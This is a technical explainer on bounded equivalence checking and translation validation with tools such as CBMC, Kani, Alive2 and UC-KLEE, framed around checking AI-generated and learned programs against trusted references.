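# Checking AI-written and learned programs against a reference by bounded equivalence checking

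## Programs, specifications and what a certificate says

Bounded equivalence checking compares a new program with an older or simpler one that people already trust. A tool searches for an input on which the two give different results, within stated limits such as a maximum input size and run length. A completed search covers every case within those limits, whereas a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Engineers have compared chip designs in a similar way for decades. The method is now also used to check programs that language models write and learned programs, which come from training or search and include neural networks, control policies and discovered algorithms.

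The limits are needed because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and faster computers do not change it.

A conventional translator from one programming language to another follows a fixed procedure that someone could in principle prove correct once, for everything it will ever produce. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, point out that translators built on language models have no such procedure to verify, so each output has to be checked separately. Often there is a reference to check it against. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how Anthropic's model Claude ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The original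 had 535,496 lines. The port took 11 days, where Sumner (who works for Anthropic, Bun's owner) had expected a small team to need a year. To review a change that added more than a million lines, he used a test suite with a million assertions and further instances of Claude instructed to find faults. The old program was available throughout for comparison.

### The terms, on one small function

The function below answers whether any number occurs twice in a list. It appears in two versions.

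```python
def reference(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(a)):
            if a[i] == a[j]:
                return True
    return False

def fast(a):
    s = list(a)
    sort(s)
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] == s[i - 1]:
            return True
    return False
```

The `reference` version compares every pair. On a million different numbers it makes about 500 billion comparisons, but a reader can easily see that it is correct. The `fast` version copies the list, sorts the copy so that equal numbers are adjacent, and compares only neighbours. Kim and colleagues use a sort-and-compare function like `fast`, in C and in Rust, as their running example.

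A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Here it could be "return true exactly when two positions in the list hold the same number". A specification can also take the form of a *reference program*, a trusted program whose behaviour the new program must match, as `fast` must match `reference`. A *safety property* requires that some bad event never happens, for instance that the program never reads past the end of the list. One finite run is enough to violate it. "The program eventually answers" is not a safety property, because the answer might still come no matter how long a run has lasted.

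Two programs are *equivalent* when they give the same observable results on every input considered. For example, both versions return true on [3, 5, 3], and they also agree on every other list. Someone has to decide what counts as observable. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, AI agents rebuild existing command-line programs without access to the source code. The observable result is the text a program writes to its output and error streams, which must match the original program's text exactly on hundreds to thousands of test cases per program.

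*Refinement* is weaker than equivalence and runs in one direction. It requires only that the reference allow every behaviour of the new program. Suppose the reference may return any repeated number in a list, and the new program always returns the smallest one. The new program refines the reference, but the two are not equivalent, because on [5, 3, 5, 3] the reference allows 5 or 3 and the new program returns only 3.

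The *input class* is the set of inputs a check runs over, such as all lists of 32-bit integers. The *bound* is a limit on loop iterations, recursion depth, data size or time steps, such as at most eight iterations of any loop. A *counterexample* is a concrete input on which the program breaks the specification or differs from the reference. For example, [3, 5, 3] is a counterexample for `fast` without its call to `sort`, because the function finds no equal neighbours and returns false even though 3 appears twice.

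The checker uses a solver to find counterexamples. A *SAT solver* finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or shows that none exist. For "(a or b) and not a", it returns a = false, b = true. An *SMT solver* also handles data such as numbers and arrays. Given x + y = 10 and x > y + 3, it might return x = 7, y = 3. The checker gives the solver a formula whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples, so "no solution" means that the checker found no difference.

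### The four parts of a certificate

A passed check yields a certificate, that is, evidence that a program meets a specification. Every bounded certificate has this form:

> For all inputs in class D, in all executions within bound k, under environment model M, property P holds.

The *environment model* is a simplified stand-in for whatever surrounds the program: its callers, the libraries it uses, the hardware, sometimes the physical world. In a certificate for `fast`, D might be all lists of 32-bit integers and k might be eight rounds of any loop. M might include the assumption that `sort` puts a list in ascending order without adding or losing anything. P is "returns the same answer as `reference`". This certificate covers every list of up to eight numbers, along with some longer lists on which the loops stop early. That is more than 2²⁵⁶ lists, far more than any test suite could cover.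 A faulty program can still get a certificate because of any one of the four parts.

If D contains only sorted lists, the version without the call to `sort` also passes the check. That version can still give wrong results when a caller passes an unsorted list, a risk that is easy to miss if the function's usual caller sorts its data.

Suppose a model has written a version that copies at most the first 100 numbers into a fixed buffer and ignores the rest. With k = 8 this version passes, because it does the same thing as `fast` on short lists. With k = 200 the solver can return a counterexample, such as a list of 101 numbers in which the first 100 are all different and the last repeats one of them. The program, D, M and P are the same in both checks.

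M is easier to overlook. The certificate above concerns an idealised `sort`. A real one might compare two numbers by subtracting them and testing the sign of the result. For 32-bit numbers far apart, that subtraction typically overflows and gives the wrong sign. An insertion sort with this comparison leaves the list [0, 1500000000, −1500000000, 0] unchanged, so the two zeros stay apart and `fast` returns false. A solver could find this list if the check included the real sorting code. With the idealised `sort`, the check passes, and the certificate holds for the model but not for the real program. Kim and colleagues prove correctness relative to their own models of the C and Rust libraries, and explicitly list as assumptions that the models match the real libraries.

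Suppose `fast` sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy. It still returns the right answer, so a certificate that covers only the answer still holds, even though the caller's list has been reordered. If P also requires the list to be unchanged, [2, 1] is a counterexample. The check by Kim and colleagues guards against this by comparing both the returned value and the contents of any memory the caller passed by pointer.

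Some certificates have no bound k. Kim and colleagues produce proofs that cover executions of any length, but the other three parts remain. Their D for the duplicate function, for example, consists of lists whose length fits the machine's size limit. Another example comes from *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the developers of Lean, a proof assistant (a system whose small kernel checks every step of a proof). Claude rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed buffer gives back the original data at every compression level. The theorem restricts D to inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, because of how the AI built the proof; compression itself doesn't require that limit. P is the round-trip property, which would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both copied their input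 unchanged. The evidence that the Lean code behaves like the real zlib is that it passed the library's test suite.

### What a program inherits from its reference

People compare a new program with a trusted one because they hope the trust will carry over, and to some extent it does. Let φ(x, y) be a requirement on an input x and an answer y. If φ(x, reference(x)) holds and fast(x) = reference(x) for every x in D, then φ(x, fast(x)) also holds for every x in D. This is true even of requirements that nobody has written down or thought of. Refinement works similarly for safety properties. If no behaviour of the reference is bad, and every behaviour of the new program is also a behaviour of the reference, then no behaviour of the new program is bad.

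Both arguments require φ, or the bad event, to concern something the check compared. For example, an old library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, may take the same time whatever the secret key is, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the key by timing it. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes an imagined AI rewrite of such a library with one branch that depends on bits of the key. The rewrite passes every test, and it would also pass an equivalence check on outputs because every output is correct, but it would no longer resist timing attacks. Neither argument applies to inputs outside D or runs beyond k.

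Errors in the reference carry over by the same argument. Suppose the inner loop of `reference` started at i + 2 by mistake, so that it never compared neighbours. On [4, 4] it would return false. A new program that copied the mistake would pass, and the correct `fast` would fail, with [4, 4] as the counterexample. A counterexample shows only that the two programs differ, so somebody still has to decide which of them is wrong.

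Sumner ported Bun from Zig to Rust because the Zig version kept having memory errors, including crashes from using memory after it was freed, and nobody wanted the Rust version to reproduce them. A refinement check can allow such repairs. Using freed memory is typically undefined behaviour, meaning the language guarantees nothing about what follows, so the check can accept anything the new program does in that case. A logic error, however, has a definite result, which a port must repeat to match the reference.

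A reference can also supply requirements that a written specification lacks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language whose tools prove properties of the code. One agent swapped two fields in the derivation of encryption keys for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. No proof obligation covered the order of those fields, so the tools still proved everything the specification required. The handshake also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation that other SSH software has to work with.

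### Why the question has become pressing

In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. She cites more modest evidence for the speed, a MirrorCode task involving a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines that would take a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the task in 14 hours for $251, but that the original code was probably in the model's training data. Claude's work on Bun is closer to the speed Ammann describes, peaking at about 1,300 lines a minute.

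The best numbers for the other half of the claim, that checking has fallen behind, come from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which the firm set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, so the study found no sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and had no cap on spending for the tools. Practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone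 No Longer Scales* (2026) gave a similar account, and one estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as generating the code.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Such proofs used to take too much work. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs much easier to produce, since a proof checker rejects any invalid attempt and the model can try again. The difficulty is then making sure that the specification states the properties people care about. Ammann similarly writes of her own programme that, as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. In a bounded certificate, these are D, k, M and P.

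In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the Lean developers suggest a shortcut, which is to use an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification. A person and an AI write this simple version together, and the AI then writes an efficient one and proves the two equivalent, which is the relation between `reference` and `fast`. This requires somebody who can write the simple version or already has an old one. That is easy enough for a sorting routine or a compression library, but nobody has such a program for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, so its specification has to take some other form.

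## How a bounded equivalence check works

The two C functions below count the binary digits in which two 32-bit numbers differ. For 5 and 6, which are 101 and 110 in binary, the answer is 2.

```c
unsigned reference(unsigned x, unsigned y) {
    unsigned n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
        if (((x >> i) & 1) != ((y >> i) & 1))
            n++;
    return n;
}

unsigned generated(unsigned x, unsigned y) {
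    unsigned z = x ^ y;      // has a 1 wherever x and y differ
    unsigned n = 0;
    while (z != 0) {
        z = z & (z - 1);     // turns the lowest 1 into a 0
        n++;
    }
    return n;
}
```

The `reference` version checks all 32 positions in turn. The `generated` version, a shortcut of the kind a language model might propose, marks each differing position with a 1 and then removes the 1s one at a time, so its loop runs only twice for 5 and 6. *Bounded model checking* can compare the two by turning all executions up to a bound into one logical formula and using a solver to search for a violation.

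### From two functions to one formula

The check starts from a *harness*, a small program that sets up the inputs, calls the code under check and states the property. Here is one for CBMC, a bounded model checker for C:

```c
unsigned nondet_uint(void);

void harness(void) {
    unsigned x = nondet_uint();
    unsigned y = nondet_uint();
    assert(generated(x, y) == reference(x, y));
}
```

This harness looks like a unit test, except that x and y are *symbolic* inputs, which CBMC treats as unknowns to solve for. The harness passes the same x and y to both functions, combining the functions into a single program whose assertion fails exactly when they disagree. If the functions modified memory, each would need its own copy, because otherwise the second function would start with the first function's changes.

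These functions accept every pair of numbers, so the harness has no precondition. A function that divides x by y would need the line `__CPROVER_assume(y != 0);` before the calls, and CBMC would then discard every execution in which y is zero. Such assumptions define the input class D. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, warn that an assumption does not affect assertions that come before it, and that a check passes vacuously if no input satisfies its assumptions.

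CBMC then removes the loops, since a formula has a fixed size and cannot repeat itself. With a bound of k = 3, the loop in `generated` becomes three nested copies of its body:

```c
if (z != 0) {
    z = z & (z - 1);  n++;
    if (z != 0) {
        z = z & (z - 1);  n++;
        if (z != 0) {
            z = z & (z - 1);  n++;
        }
    }
}
```

This *unrolled* code does the same as the loop whenever x and y differ in at most three positions. The loop in `reference` always runs 32 times, so we give it a separate bound of 32 and unroll it into 32 copies of its body.

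A program variable changes as the program runs, but an unknown in a formula has only one value. CBMC therefore introduces a fresh unknown for every assignment. Let z₀ and n₀ be the values before the loop, and zᵢ and nᵢ the values after i copies of the body:

> z₀ = x ⊕ y and n₀ = 0
>
> zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ & (zᵢ − 1) if zᵢ ≠ 0, and otherwise zᵢ
>
> nᵢ₊₁ = nᵢ + 1 if zᵢ ≠ 0, and otherwise nᵢ

The body of `reference` yields similar equations, ending in its result r. Let E be all of these equations together, so that each solution of E describes one execution of the combined program. The property P is n₃ = r. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the solver's task as

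> E ∧ ¬P

or in words, "this is an execution, and the property fails in it".

### What the solver's answer means

If the formula is *satisfiable*, the solver has found values that make it true, and CBMC translates them back into a step-by-step trace through the source code. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate this on a function that computes absolute values. With overflow checking switched on, the solver took about 4 milliseconds to find that the function fails on −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer. In an equivalence check, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running both functions on it. If their results agree, the environment model probably allowed behavior that can't occur in the real environment.

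If the formula is *unsatisfiable*, no execution described by E breaks P. This *bounded verdict* holds only for the chosen D, k and M, and a checker can reach it without having any property to check. When Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on the same absolute-value function without overflow checking, it printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", although the code contained no assertions.

A *timeout* means the solver stopped before reaching an answer. It is not even weak evidence of equivalence, because the solver can time out on faulty programs as well as correct ones.

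### Why one query covers 2⁶⁴ pairs

Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take about 585 years. The solver instead treats x and y as 64 unknown bits, and each operation in the program as a set of constraints between bits. For example, the lowest bit of z₀ is 1 exactly when the lowest bits of x and y differ. If the solver sets those two bits equal, the lowest bit of z₀ must be 0 whatever the other 62 input bits are, so this one step applies to half of all pairs.

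When a trial assignment contradicts the rest of the formula, a modern solver finds which bits caused the contradiction and records that combination to avoid trying it again. A contradiction that involves three input bits rules out 2⁶¹ input pairs at once. If the recorded contradictions rule out every assignment, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The contradictions may not involve so few bits. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and some operations, notoriously multiplication, make this much more likely. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in full involves 1,024 products of single bits, and the middle bits of the result depend on hundreds of them, so fixing a few input bits determines very little of the result. Division and remainder are at least as hard. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tried to check Euclid's algorithm for the greatest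 common divisor, whose loop computes one remainder per round. The loop runs at most 93 times for 64-bit numbers, so a sufficient bound was easy to find, but the check did not finish within an hour.

Memory causes a different problem, because if a program writes to a[i] and i is unknown, the write could change any element of the array, and every later read has to allow for all of those cases. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) listed this among CBMC's weaknesses at the time, since the formula grew with the size of the arrays. Buffers of unknown length also make checks harder. Kolyakov and colleagues ran 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects, and 57 did not complete. In 22 of those, they found features that can take a lot of computation, such as unbounded loops, recursion or buffers of unknown length. The amount of code was a poor guide to difficulty,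 since checks that covered similar numbers of lines differed in solving time by a factor of up to 10,000.

When the two programs are similar, a checker can avoid some of this work. *ARDiff* (2020) prunes code that both versions share. If both programs apply the same complicated calculation to the same values, the checker can replace it in both with the same symbol, which stands for an unspecified result. This is often enough to prove that the programs agree, without the solver having to handle the multiplications inside the calculation.

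### Executions longer than the bound

The inputs x = 0 and y = 15 differ in four bits, so the loop in `generated` needs four rounds. With k = 3, the check has only three copies of the loop body, and z₃ is still not zero after the last one. A checker can handle such executions in two ways, and a passed check means something very different in each.

An *unwinding assumption* adds z₃ = 0 to the description of executions:

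> E ∧ (z₃ = 0) ∧ (n₃ ≠ r)

Any execution that needs a fourth round now fails to satisfy the formula, so the checker excludes it without warning. The formula has no solution and the check passes, but the check has compared the functions only on pairs that differ in at most three positions, or about one pair in 780,000.

An *unwinding assertion* adds z₃ = 0 to the property instead:

> E ∧ ((n₃ ≠ r) ∨ (z₃ ≠ 0))

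Now x = 0 and y = 15 is a solution, and the tool reports a failed unwinding assertion. The bound is too small, so the check has not yet determined whether the functions differ. The user can raise k and try again. At k = 32 the assertion must hold, because z initially has at most 32 one bits. If the whole formula then has no solution, the functions agree on all 2⁶⁴ input pairs. A bound like this is a *completeness threshold*, meaning that finding no violation within it proves that none exists.

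Suppose the model had ended `generated` with `return n & 31;`, which keeps only the last five binary digits of the count. The function would then be correct except when all 32 positions differ, where it would return 0 instead of 32. Under an unwinding assumption, it passes at every bound from 1 to 31. Under an unwinding assertion, the checker reports that each of those bounds is too small, and at 32 the solver can return a real counterexample such as x = 0 and y = 4,294,967,295.

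The assumption can easily exclude every execution. If the user sets a bound of 3 for all loops, it also applies to `reference`, which always takes 32 rounds. That leaves no executions to check, so the check passes no matter what `generated` does. Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of CBMC's manual, gives a similar example in which a loop of 10,000 rounds is followed by an assertion that always fails. With a small bound, CBMC never reaches the assertion.

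CBMC also has an option that lets an execution leave an unfinished loop and continue with the code after it. In the example, x = 0 and y = 15 would then give n₃ = 3 and r = 4, even though the real functions agree on this input. Diffblue warns that counterexamples found with this option may be spurious.

The CBMC tutorial *Loop unwinding* shows the effect of unwinding assertions on a program that fills an array of unknown length with zeros and then checks that every element is zero. With a limit of 11, CBMC reports success without unwinding assertions but failure with them, because the array could be too long for that limit. The tutorial also notes that a limit of 11 allows only ten rounds, because the final test of the loop condition counts as one. The bit-counting functions therefore need a limit of 33.

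### Separate bounds for nested loops

Nested loops make bounds expensive, because the copies multiply. Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, start from this program, to which somebody has added the line with the `if`:

```c
for (int nl = 0; nl < iterations; nl++)
    for (int i = 0; i < LEN_1D; i++)
        if (i < 2)                      // the edit
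            a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

The original updates every element of `a`, but the edited version updates only the first two, so they first differ at i = 2, in the third iteration of the inner loop. Jelvani and colleagues used Alive2, a tool that compares a compiler's output with its input. Alive2 does not check executions longer than the bound, so it accepts the edit when the bound is 1 or 2.

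A bound of 3 on both loops exposes the fault but produces nine copies of the loop body. A single pass of the outer loop over a three-element array also exposes it, so bounds of 1 on the outer loop and 3 on the inner loop need only three copies. Alive2 originally accepted only one bound for all loops, and Jelvani and colleagues changed it to accept one per loop.

Nobody knows in advance which loop hides a fault, so they also wrote a search. With n loops and bounds from 1 to k there are kⁿ combinations. The search picks one at random and runs Alive2 on it:

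- If the programs match, the search marks every combination with equal or smaller bounds as verified too, because the larger check already included all of those executions.
- If Alive2 times out, the search gives up on every combination with equal or larger bounds. It presumes that a bigger query would also time out, which is likely but not certain.
- If Alive2 finds a counterexample, the search stops and reports it.

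The search then picks another unmarked combination and continues until none are left. With bounds up to 15, a function with five loops has 759,375 combinations, but for most functions that showed gains, the search had to run at most about a tenth of them.

The experiments compared unoptimised with optimised versions of the same code, with a limit of ten seconds per solver query. Jelvani and colleagues could run 119 of the 138 functions in TSVC, a collection of small, loop-heavy functions for testing compilers. On 22 of them, separate bounds verified combinations that no single bound could reach. The increase in the number of verified combinations ranged from a few percent to more than a doubling. Larger programs benefited much less. Separate bounds helped on 4 of 86 functions in the audio encoder oggenc and 5 of 56 in the database SQLite. They helped on none in the compression programs bzip2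 and gzip, where most queries timed out whatever the bounds.

These figures count combinations of bounds, which can be a poor measure of how much behaviour the check compared. For the TSVC function s114, which has three nested loops, Alive2 could verify a single bound of at most 10 for all three. Setting a separate bound for each loop also allowed (15, 15, 6) and (15, 2, 15). A single bound of 15 would have meant 3,375 copies of the loop body. But in the code as the paper prints it, the outer loop runs 200 × (iterations / LEN_2D) times. This is integer division, so the loop runs either not at all or at least 200 times. With a bound of 15 or less on that loop, Alive2 drops every execution that enters it, so all the verified combinations cover only the case where both versions do nothing. An unwinding assertion would have failed at every bound up to 15.

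### CBMC and Kani

To run the bit-counting check with CBMC, the user puts the two functions and the harness into one file and types:

```
cbmc check.c --function harness --unwind 33 --unwinding-assertions
```

CBMC parses the C code, translates it into a simpler internal language of assignments and jumps, unrolls the loops and builds the formula. It works at the level of individual bits, so arithmetic wraps around or overflows in the formula as it does on the machine. The `--unwindset` option sets the bound for each loop individually.

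Kani, developed at Amazon Web Services, does the same for Rust. It uses the front end of the ordinary Rust compiler and translates the compiler's intermediate form of the program into CBMC's internal language, which CBMC then checks. Delmas and colleagues chose an intermediate form that still contains facts about Rust's types, for example that a truth value is always 0 or 1. A Kani harness differs from the C one mainly in notation. `kani::any()` creates a symbolic input, `kani::assume` states a precondition, and the line `#[kani::unwind(33)]` above the harness sets the bound. If the bound is too small, Kani reports a failed unwinding assertion.

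Kani also checks automatically for arithmetic overflow, division by zero, out-of-bounds access and similar faults. This helps in an equivalence check, because two functions that both crash on the same input would otherwise count as agreeing. For instance, in a Rust version of `generated`, computing z − 1 when z is zero would cause a crash. The loop condition prevents this, and Kani would verify that it does.

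### Earlier checks by symbolic execution

Researchers compared pairs of programs this way long before language models wrote code. *Differential symbolic execution* (Person, Dwyer and colleagues, 2008) used symbolic execution. This technique also runs code on unknown inputs, but it follows one path at a time and collects the conditions that lead down that path. Smith and Dill verified real implementations of block ciphers, the building blocks of much encryption. These ciphers have a fixed input size and a fixed number of rounds, so every loop unrolls completely and no execution exceeds the bound.

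*Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* (Ramos and Engler, 2011) presented UC-KLEE, a tool that needs no handwritten harness. The user names two C functions, and the tool generates their inputs. When the code follows a pointer whose value is unknown, UC-KLEE allocates a block of unknown bytes for it and continues. It saves the memory before running one function, restores it before running the other, and uses a solver to check whether the two can leave different values in any memory reachable from the arguments or the return value. If both functions crash with the same error, UC-KLEE counts that as agreement.

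In one of their examples, UC-KLEE compared two functions that find the lowest 1 in a 32-bit number. One tests each position in a loop, and the other repeatedly halves the range it searches. UC-KLEE proved them equivalent in 6.8 seconds after exploring 33 paths, one for each possible answer from 0 to 32. Following paths one at a time works less well for the bit-counting `reference` above, because its 32 independent branches give 2³² paths. A bounded model checker needs only 32 conditional equations.

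Ramos and Engler ran UC-KLEE on 143 functions that appear in both Newlib and uClibc, two widely used implementations of the standard C library. The tool explored every path for 66 of them and found no difference, which establishes equivalence only for a single call with inputs up to a fixed size. It found differences in 57 functions, and at least seven of those differences were real bugs. For example, Newlib's `remove` failed on directories, which POSIX requires it to delete. Many of the other differences came from ambiguities in the POSIX standard, where neither library was wrong. UC-KLEE ran out of time on another 15 functions and could not finish the remaining five because of its own limitations.

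Ramos and Engler also tested UC-KLEE by comparing 622 uClibc functions with identical copies. The tool reported 12 differences, all necessarily false. Such self-comparisons had exposed so many faults in its original method of tracking pointers that they discarded it and designed a simpler one.

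## Translation validation of each generated program

*Translation validation* checks each program a translator produces against the program it was given, instead of proving the translator itself correct. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this in *Translation Validation* (1998) for compilers used in safety-critical embedded systems. Proving a compiler correct was extremely hard, and even a minor revision meant redoing the proof, which discouraged changes to proved compilers. A check that compares only the input and output programs does not depend on how the compiler works.

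In their design, an analyser compares a program in SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, with the C code generated from it. If the C code is correct, the analyser writes a proof, and a separate program, simple enough for a person to inspect, checks the proof. If the analyser cannot match the two programs, it produces a scenario in which they behave differently.

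Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC, a widely used C compiler. His tool compared the program before and after each of the compiler's optimisation passes. Here is a simplified version of his example:

```c
/* before */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = g * i + 3;

/* after */
r = 3;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    a[i] = r;
    r = r + g;
}
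```

The optimised loop replaces the multiplication with a running total. To show that both loops write the same numbers, the tool needs a *simulation relation*, a set of equations between the two programs' variables that hold at matching points. Here, i is the same in both programs and r = g·i + 3 at the start of every round. The second equation holds in the first round, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds in one round, adding g to r gives g·(i + 1) + 3, so it also holds in the next. This argument covers any number of rounds, so the check has no bound k.

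Finding the relation is the hard part. Necula's tool used heuristics to find it, based on what GCC's passes usually do. It worked on programs as large as GCC itself and the Linux kernel, although it made compilation four times slower. When the heuristics failed, the tool reported an error in correct code. This was rare for most optimisations, but for some it happened in about 10% of functions.

Translation validation suits language models, which have no fixed algorithm to verify, and the same validator still works when the model is replaced. However, the early tools could run automatically because they relied on known patterns in the translator's output. Pnueli and colleagues saw no chance of an algorithm that could find the necessary relation between two arbitrary programs, but theirs could find it because the code generator always arranged its output in the same way. A language model may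 restructure a program in any way. One response is to limit the number of loop iterations and leave the search to a solver. Kim and colleagues instead have AI agents look for the relation and write the proof, which a proof assistant then checks.

### Undefined behaviour and poison

Necula's example depends on the assumption that writing to `a[i]` never changes `g`. If `i` ran past the end of the array, the write could change `g`, and the two loops might then write different numbers. GCC and Necula's tool both ignore this possibility because writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour in C, so any result counts as correct.

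The details matter most in LLVM, a toolkit that compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift share. These compilers translate source code into a common intermediate language, LLVM IR, which LLVM then optimises. LLVM IR has two forms of undefined behaviour, immediate and deferred. Dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer is immediate undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything.

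The deferred form is a special value called *poison*, which an operation returns when it has no meaningful result. For example, shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places or more gives different results on ARM and x86 processors, so LLVM defines the result as poison. Arithmetic passes poison on, so poison + 1 is also poison. Poison is harmless if the program never uses it, but branching on it is immediate undefined behaviour. Deferring undefined behaviour lets the optimiser, for example, move a calculation out of a loop even if the original program might never have run it.

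LLVM IR also has a deferred value called *undef*, which stands for an arbitrary value that may differ at every use, so x + x can be odd if x is undef. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that undef has caused much confusion and that LLVM has now deprecated it.

### The three clauses of refinement

Since optimisers routinely exploit undefined behaviour, a validator for LLVM has to check refinement instead of equivalence. Call the program before the change the *source* and the program after it the *target*. Liao and colleagues define refinement by what the target may do on each input:

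- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any other value, but it must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns a defined value, the target must return the same value, again without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

For programs with no undefined behaviour, only the third clause applies, and refinement is the same as equivalence.

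Suppose an optimiser replaces `x + 1 > x` with `true`, where x is a signed 32-bit number. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so a C compiler can mark the addition with the flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap"), which makes the result poison if the addition overflows. Both versions return true for every x below the maximum, 2,147,483,647. At the maximum, the addition gives poison, so the comparison is poison too. The second clause then allows the target to return true, so the replacement is correct.

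In a language where integers wrap around, such as Java, the addition has no such flag. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648, so the source returns false. Because false is a defined value, the third clause requires the target to return false too. The replacement is wrong, and x = 2,147,483,647 is the only counterexample.

The opposite change, from `true` to `x + 1 > x` with the flag, is wrong for the same x, because the source returns a defined value and the target returns poison.

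A C programmer might have written `x + 1 > x` to detect overflow. The optimiser removes that test, and the validator correctly accepts the change. Similarly, if an old C program relied on undefined behaviour that happened to be useful on its users' machines, a port can refine the old program and still break their work.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

Alive2 checks these clauses with an SMT solver. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, designed it to work without hints from LLVM or changes to it. For each intermediate result, Alive2 builds two expressions, one for the value and one that is true when the result is poison. If x itself is an ordinary number, the example above looks like this:

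| | Value | Poison when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source: `x + 1` with `nsw` | x + 1, wrapped to 32 bits | x = 2,147,483,647 |
| Source: `x + 1 > x` | result of the comparison | x = 2,147,483,647 |
| Target: `true` | true | never |

Alive2 then asks the solver a series of questions. One is whether the target can trigger immediate undefined behaviour when the source does not, and another is whether it can return poison when the source does not. Here neither can happen. Alive2 also asks whether the two values can differ when the source's value is defined:

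> x ≠ 2,147,483,647 ∧ ¬(x + 1 > x)

This formula has no solution, so the target refines the source. Without the flag, the condition x ≠ 2,147,483,647 disappears, and the solver returns that number as a counterexample. Alive2 runs seven checks in all, starting with whether the preconditions can ever hold, because if they can't, the target would pass vacuously.

Alive2 models memory as separate numbered blocks, one for each global variable, each local variable stored in memory, and each allocation. A pointer is a block number and an offset into that block. A pointer that runs past the end of its block therefore never reaches a neighbouring variable, and using it to read or write is immediate undefined behaviour. Each byte is either ordinary data, part of a pointer, or poison. When the functions finish, Alive2 compares the contents of memory as well as the returned values.

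How far Alive2 has to unroll the loops depends on the optimisation. An optimiser may use instructions that process many numbers at once, so one iteration of the new loop does the work of 32 iterations of the old one. Alive2 then has to unroll the old loop 64 times to cover two iterations of the new one.

Alive2 also limits the solver's time and memory, and it checks one function at a time. It assumes that a call to an unknown function can return any result and change memory in any way, but it does not allow the target to make a call that the source does not make. When LLVM code uses an unsupported feature, Alive2 substitutes an arbitrary result where it can and does not report counterexamples that depend on that result. Lopes and colleagues made these choices to avoid false alarms, accepting that the tool would miss some bugs.

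### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite. LLVM seldom failed these tests, but they compare the optimiser's output with the text a developer expected, so a test can pass even when that output is wrong. Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs them. From the rest, Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time the paper appeared.

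One bug involved a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, where every addition had the `nsw` flag. LLVM rearranged the sum as (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do the first two additions at once. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, adding from left to right gives 0, then 100, then 0. In the rearranged version, a + c is 200, which exceeds the largest signed 8-bit number, 127, so the result is poison instead of 0. The fix was to drop the flag from the new additions, which then wrap around and still give the correct final sum.

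Other bugs arose because LLVM's developers did not agree on what LLVM IR means. The documentation for the `select` instruction, which chooses between two values according to a condition, was vague about poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which led LLVM to miscompile real programs. LLVM also replaced `select x, y, false` with `and x, y`, but if x is false and y is poison, the `select` returns false while the `and` returns poison. To fix such problems, the developers had to agree on a meaning before they could tell which code was wrong. The work led to eight patches to the LLVM Language Reference, which defines LLVM IR.

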